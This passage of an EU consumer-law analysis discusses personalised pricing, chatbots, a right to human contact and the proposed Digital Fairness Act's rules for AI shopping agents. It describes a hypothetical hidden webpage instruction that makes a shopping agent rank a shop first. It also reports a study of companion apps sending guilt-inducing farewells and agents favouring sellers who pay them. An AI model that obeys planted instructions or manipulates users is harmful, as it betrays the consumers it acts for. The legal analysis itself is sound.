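Suppose Marta's app shows her the coat for €100 and another adult, Jonas, the same coat for €80, because their profiles suggest that she will pay more. Under current law, the shop must tell them that it has personalised the price and must comply with data protection law, but it doesn't have to disclose the parameters. If it meets both requirements, the price difference is probably legal, unless a court finds the practice unfair under the UCPD's general principles.

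BEUC would ban prices based on tracking or profiling, except for reductions. The outcome would depend on the coat's normal price. If that is €80, Marta's price would be an illegal increase. If it is €100, Jonas's price would be a lawful discount, provided the shop clearly tells customers about the discount and discloses the parameters behind it. The shop could therefore raise its official price to €100 and give discounts to almost everyone except people like Marta. BEUC also wants shops to compare prices only with the lowest retail price of the past 30 days. That might limit this practice, although the rule would be hard to apply to prices that only one customer saw.

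Article 13 of the DFA would probably not help Marta. It prohibits personalised pricing based on profiling only when the pricing is reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Marta is an adult who shops late at night. If her profile also recorded that her husband had just died, the shop might well know that she was vulnerable, and the dispute would be about whether paying €20 more counts as harm.

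BEUC acknowledges that personalised pricing could lower some prices but thinks businesses have little incentive to do this. They may sometimes have one, though. Suppose Jonas will pay at most €80 for a coat and Marta at most €100, and each coat costs the shop €65. If the shop must set a single price, it will choose €100, because selling only to Marta earns it €35, while selling to both at €80 earns it €30. With personalised prices, it could also sell Jonas a coat for €80, raising its profit to €50, and Marta would still pay €100.

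If the coat costs the shop only €50, a single price of €80 earns a profit of €60 and a single price of €100 earns €50. Without personalised pricing the shop would charge everyone €80, so personalisation costs Marta €20. BEUC's exception for discounts protects Jonas in the first case, but in the second it lets the shop keep charging Marta €100 as long as that counts as the normal price.

The US Federal Trade Commission found in early 2025 that retailers frequently personalise prices, using data from a customer's location to mouse movements on a page. The finding does not show whether most customers are in Jonas's position or Marta's. A ban is easier to justify for goods that people cannot do without, such as medicine, because a sick person's willingness to pay mostly reflects need.

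## AI chatbots and AI agents that act for consumers

Marta might also talk to AI. If her coat doesn't arrive, the clothing app's chatbot may be the only one to answer her complaint, when she needs someone who can solve the problem. In the evenings she might talk to a general chatbot or a companion app, whose maker may design the conversation to hold her attention or sell her things. She might also let an AI agent, a system that acts for her, buy the next coat. The law would then need rules on whether she agreed to the purchase and who pays for a mistake. BEUC's 2025 paper makes specific demands about customer service and agents but has much less on persuasion in conversation.

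### The right to reach a human

BEUC reports that, according to the Fitness Check, 44% of consumers had difficulty solving a problem with a business because they could reach only an automated chatbot. The figure counts everyone who had ever had this experience, so it doesn't show how often it happens or whether an employee would have done better. The European Commission notes that the evaluation covered 2017 to 2023. Many customer service chatbots followed fixed scripts in those years, so the figure is also becoming outdated.

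BEUC also cites the consultation for the Fitness Check, in which 65% of respondents wanted a right to contact a human on request when businesses use AI chatbots for complaints and other inquiries. The respondents chose to take part, as in the later consultation on the DFA, so the figure doesn't measure how many Europeans want this right.

Newer chatbots understand questions much better, but that may not be what a customer needs. If a shop's app shows a parcel as delivered when it never arrived, a chatbot can understand the complaint perfectly and still have no authority to give a refund. If the shop gave it that authority, the customer might never ask for a human.

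BEUC wants consumers to have the right to speak to a person who represents the business, "at least if they have already concluded a contract". Businesses would have to show an easily accessible telephone number that leads to a human. EU law already requires online sellers to give a telephone number before a sale, but it doesn't generally require a person to answer it. Requiring a telephone line goes further than BEUC's evidence, because the 44% had been unable to speak *or exchange messages* with an employee, and a prompt email from a human might have satisfied many of them.

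Some consumers already have a similar right. In July 2026, Wilson's *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* reported that shoppers would soon be able to ask for human help under EU rules that Ireland's Department of Finance was implementing. The department's role suggests that these are the rules of Directive (EU) 2023/2673, which member states had to apply from 19 June 2026. If so, the right covers financial services sold at a distance, such as online loans and insurance, but not goods such as clothes.

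The directive also differs from BEUC's demand on timing. When a financial company uses online tools such as chatbots, the customer can insist on human intervention before signing, but can do so afterwards only "in justified cases". BEUC cares most about the period after signing, when the business already has the customer's money.

The DFA may not add much on a right to human contact. The European Commission's opening summary lists dark patterns, influencer marketing, addictive design and several other subjects, but not human contact. It does include "fairness in contracts", which is broad enough to cover such a right.

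The obvious objection is cost. Wilson acknowledges that chatbots may have saved online retailers time and money, and a shop that must employ more staff will probably recover some of the expense through its prices. Customers who are happy with the chatbot would then help pay for the staff that other customers need. BEUC's minimum version reduces this cost by leaving out people who are only browsing, and a shop whose chatbot solves most problems should get few calls. A staffed telephone line would still be a burden for a business with two employees. Letting small traders answer in writing within a fixed time would meet most of the need for less money.

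### Persuasion in conversation

In March 2023, soon after ChatGPT became popular, BEUC called on EU and national authorities to investigate it and similar chatbots. BEUC's 2025 paper lists "AI-enabled manipulation" among new forms of unfair practice and chatbots among services with addictive design, but it does not develop either point. The best evidence on this subject therefore comes from other sources.

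De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied 1,200 farewells from popular companion apps and found that the apps gave emotionally manipulative replies to more than a third of them. Some replies made users feel guilty for leaving, while others hinted at something they would miss. The researchers then tested such replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones raised engagement after the goodbye to as much as 14 times the level after a neutral reply. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the effect.

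The study, which is not BEUC's, compares what people do with and without the manipulative message, a difference BEUC's surveys can't measure. The 14-fold figure is the largest effect, and it may mean only a few extra messages, because most people write little after saying goodbye. The same tactics also made users more likely to say they would leave the app, which gives companies some reason to avoid them.

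A chatbot's manipulative farewell may take only the user's time. The UCPD could still apply if courts accept the Commission's broad reading of "transactional decision". The DFA's off switch for addictive features would be less useful, because it would not cover guilt-inducing goodbyes unless the Commission added them. Chatbot makers based outside the EU would also have to follow the DFA if they target EU consumers.

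Advertising can also be harder to recognise in a chatbot's answer than on a web page. If a consumer asks a general chatbot which vacuum cleaner to buy, it might recommend a brand that has paid the chatbot's developer. On a web page, the consumer might recognise an advertisement by its position or frame, but in the chatbot's answer it appears as part of the advice. The UCPD requires traders to make commercial intent clear, and its blacklist prohibits undisclosed paid advertisements in search results. A court would have to decide whether the chatbot's answer is a search result. If it isn't, the general duty still applies, but it doesn't specify how a company should label advertising within an answer.

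A chatbot can also supply data for advertising. The Regional Court of Cologne upheld a German consumer centre's suit over Snapchat's AI chatbot, according to *Urteil* ("Judgment"), published on 15 October 2026 by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations and a member of BEUC. The court's main finding was that the chatbot unlawfully uses minors' data for advertising. Such suits normally start in regional courts, and the losing side can usually appeal.

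The Cologne case concerns the use of data, so it doesn't show that the chatbot manipulated anyone in conversation. It also somewhat supports the industry's argument for enforcing existing laws first, since the court reached its result without the DFA.

### A chatbot that would be "sad"

Suppose Jonas is looking at a €60 pair of boots in an online shop. He tells the shop's chatbot that he will think about it, and the chatbot replies that it would be sad if he left without them. A human shop assistant could say the same thing, and most people would ignore it.

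The UCPD's blacklist bans traders from explicitly telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood is in jeopardy if the consumer doesn't buy. This comes close to covering a shop's chatbot that says it is sad when a consumer doesn't buy, but it doesn't apply because a chatbot has no livelihood and expressing sadness is not a claim that one is at risk. The shop would break the rule if its chatbot claimed that a salesperson would lose her job.

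The remark might be misleading if Jonas believed he was disappointing a real person. If he knows he is talking to software, he probably won't take the sadness literally. One remark is also hardly undue influence. The case would be stronger if the chatbot repeated the line each time he refused, or if the shop used the line because it knew he was lonely.

That leaves the general clause, which would require proof that the remark is likely to change what the average consumer does. The shop may have tested the chatbot with and without the remark and kept the version that sold more boots. If so, its records would be good evidence of the effect, but Jonas can't see them. This is why BEUC's demands on the burden of proof matter here.

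The AI Act adds only limited protection. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Buying an unwanted pair of boots is hardly significant harm, so the ban would much more plausibly apply to a companion app that talked a distressed user into spending their savings.

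The Act's disclosure duty, which applies from August 2026, requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This removes the risk that Jonas thinks he has hurt a human salesperson's feelings, but it does not stop a chatbot that has disclosed that it is AI from saying it would be sad. People also respond to emotional language when they know it comes from AI, as the users of companion apps presumably knew.

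Article 10 of the DFA, the general ban on manipulative interfaces, is more promising because it doesn't require significant harm. The first issue is whether generated speech is part of an interface. The DSA defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps. If that definition applies here, the chatbot is an interface. The shop could argue that only the chat window is the interface and that the sentences in it are content.

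That argument seems weak. Article 10, as quoted by the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, covers "operating" an interface as well as designing it. A shop that instructs its chatbot to sound disappointed has made a design choice. If the chatbot produces the line unprompted, the shop is still operating it, and Article 10 applies based on the likely effect on consumers rather than the trader's intention. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by stating that the rule covers generated text and speech.

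Jonas would still need to show that the line is likely to manipulate people, unless it matches an entry on the blacklist. Dolejš writes in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the proposed list has 62 entries, one of which is presenting refusal of an offer as the wrong choice. "I would be sad" suggests leaving is unkind, but doesn't quite say it is wrong. A chatbot that told him he was making a mistake would be closer to the ban, although that could be honest advice if the boots were the only pair in his size that would survive a winter. The entry suits a button labelled "No, I like paying more" better than a conversation about the reasons for and against a purchase.

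### Why contracts assume a human reader

BEUC points out that EU consumer law assumes a human is interacting with the business. A shop must give information before the contract so that the customer can read it and decide. Courts judge whether a page is misleading by its effect on the average consumer. When an AI agent buys on the customer's behalf, the customer may see neither the information nor the page.

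Suppose a shop's website contains text that is invisible to people but readable by software, telling shopping agents to rank the shop first. Marta's agent follows the instruction and buys her a worse coat than it otherwise would have. The shop hasn't misled Marta directly, because she never visited the site. A court could treat the agent's choice as hers and find that the shop distorted it, but the "average consumer" standard is a poor guide to what would deceive an agent, since one agent may ignore hidden instructions that another follows.

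Some software already acts for consumers. BEUC's examples include a printer that orders new cartridges when its ink runs low, and services that manage subscriptions or switch energy contracts. In December 2025, BEUC expected systems that conclude, change or end contracts on their own to be widely available soon. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* (Tamim, 2025) reports that the law professor Christoph Busch had urged lawmakers earlier that year to make the DFA "agent-ready", arguing that consumer law must also work when machines carry out the transactions.

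*Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the law firm William Fry in Legal 500, describes a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity over Perplexity's Comet shopping agent, which had reached a US federal appeals court by August 2026. The court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had obtained. It held, on the record before it, that the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems under the US computer fraud statute. The firm sees a similar premise in the Commission's proposal, which treats an agent following a consumer's instructions as acting for that consumer.

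BEUC asks lawmakers to assess how existing law applies to AI agents and to close any gaps. It wants current rights preserved, including the right to information before signing up to a contract, but accepts that they may need "a specific implementation". It also wants consumers protected against unexpected actions or omissions by an agent. These demands are less detailed than its 14 proposed blacklist entries on dark patterns, and the Commission has gone further than BEUC in some respects.

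### The proposed rules on agents

Article 3 of the DFA defines an "automated system" as software that can take decisions and actions with legal effects for its user, including concluding contracts, without human intervention. The definition is separate from the AI Act's definition of AI. Dolejš cites the law firm Bristows, which says that simple shopping tools with fixed rules may therefore be covered. A system is still covered even if its user approves every purchase.

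Under Article 26, the company that offers such a system must let the consumer decide how much freedom it has. When Marta first uses her agent, she must actively choose one of these settings:

- She confirms every contract the agent proposes.
- She confirms only contracts that meet criteria she has set, for example those above a certain price.
- She confirms nothing, and the agent concludes contracts by itself.

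The consumer can change her choice at any time, and the company must record it on a durable medium, such as an email. The company must also give her understandable tools for setting the agent's parameters. Whenever the agent asks for confirmation, it must first show the main information about the contract, including the price and the seller's identity. The recitals add that she keeps her consumer rights even if she lets the agent act alone, which addresses one of BEUC's main demands.

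A stricter rule applies to conflicts of interest. If the agent's provider receives payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest involving the seller, the agent must disclose this and ask Marta to confirm, even if she has chosen full autonomy. Legal 500 compares this to a duty of loyalty and notes that an agent funded by subscriptions can therefore act alone, while one funded by commissions must keep stopping to ask.

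This is probably the most useful part of Article 26, because a consumer who delegates a purchase is unlikely to notice that the agent favoured a seller. But disclosure won't necessarily make the advice better. If Marta sees the same notice with every purchase, she may start approving purchases without reading it. The rule could also favour people who can afford a paid agent, though the advice they get would at least have fewer hidden interests behind it.

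The rule is harder to apply to a seller's own agent. Article 26 covers a retailer's shopping assistant as well as an independent agent, and a retailer profits when its assistant chooses its products. If that counts as a conflict of interest, a coffee company's app could never reorder coffee without asking, even for a customer who wants it to. Otherwise, the rule leaves out the agents with the clearest reason to favour a seller. An exception for repeat orders of a product the customer has already chosen, at a price she has approved, would let the app reorder the coffee.

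Article 27 reduces the information duties when both sides of a transaction use automated systems. This could be the "specific implementation" that BEUC accepts, since two programs don't need a well-designed information page. Whether it weakens Marta's rights depends on what she can still see afterwards, because she will need the seller's name and the terms if the coat turns out to be faulty.

Busch welcomes the agent rules. He writes in *Digitalregeln* (2026), by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, that the rules should keep consumers in control of automated purchases and that they close a gap left by the DSA and the AI Act. Dolejš reports that Busch considers them the most innovative part of the proposal and thinks the disclosure duty should keep agents from becoming "double agents". Busch knows the subject well, but his assessment is not independent, because the Commission's impact assessment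 draws on his work. Sibony and colleagues are more reserved and list AI agents among the areas where it is still to be considered whether the proposal protects consumers well.

### When an agent makes a bad choice

Choosing a setting helps Marta before the agent acts, while BEUC's demand about unexpected actions concerns what happens afterwards. The right of withdrawal already solves part of that problem. If the agent orders an ugly coat online, she can normally send it back within 14 days without giving a reason, though she may have to pay for the return.

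BEUC points out that withdrawal works much less well when the agent ends or changes a contract. Suppose Marta has an old electricity contract at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and her agent replaces it with one that costs 18 cents for three months and 30 cents after that. She can withdraw from the new contract, but this does not restore the old one, which the supplier may no longer offer. If she uses 2,500 kilowatt-hours a year and the best tariff still available is 26 cents, the mistake costs her €150 a year.

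Whether the DFA would help her depends on why the agent switched suppliers. If the new supplier paid a commission that the agent didn't disclose, the provider has breached Article 26 and she could seek compensation. If the agent misread the tariff while following her settings, there may be no breach. The three settings concern contracts that the agent proposes to conclude, so they may not cover a decision to cancel one.

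Other laws don't clearly fill the gap. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software, but it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a bad deal. Marta might have a claim under her contract with the agent's provider, depending on what the provider promised. Article 26 doesn't cover financial services, so its confirmation and conflict rules would not apply to an agent that moved her savings, although a mistake there could cost her far more than €150.

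Making the provider pay for every disappointing purchase would go too far, because people also choose bad tariffs when they read the terms themselves. A narrower rule could make the provider liable when the agent exceeds the user's instructions or misstates a term that the seller had published correctly. To apply that rule, a court would need a record of what Marta asked for, what information the agent had and what it did. The provider is the one that could keep that record, so BEUC's proposal on the burden of proof would suit this dispute better than many of the disputes BEUC designed it for.
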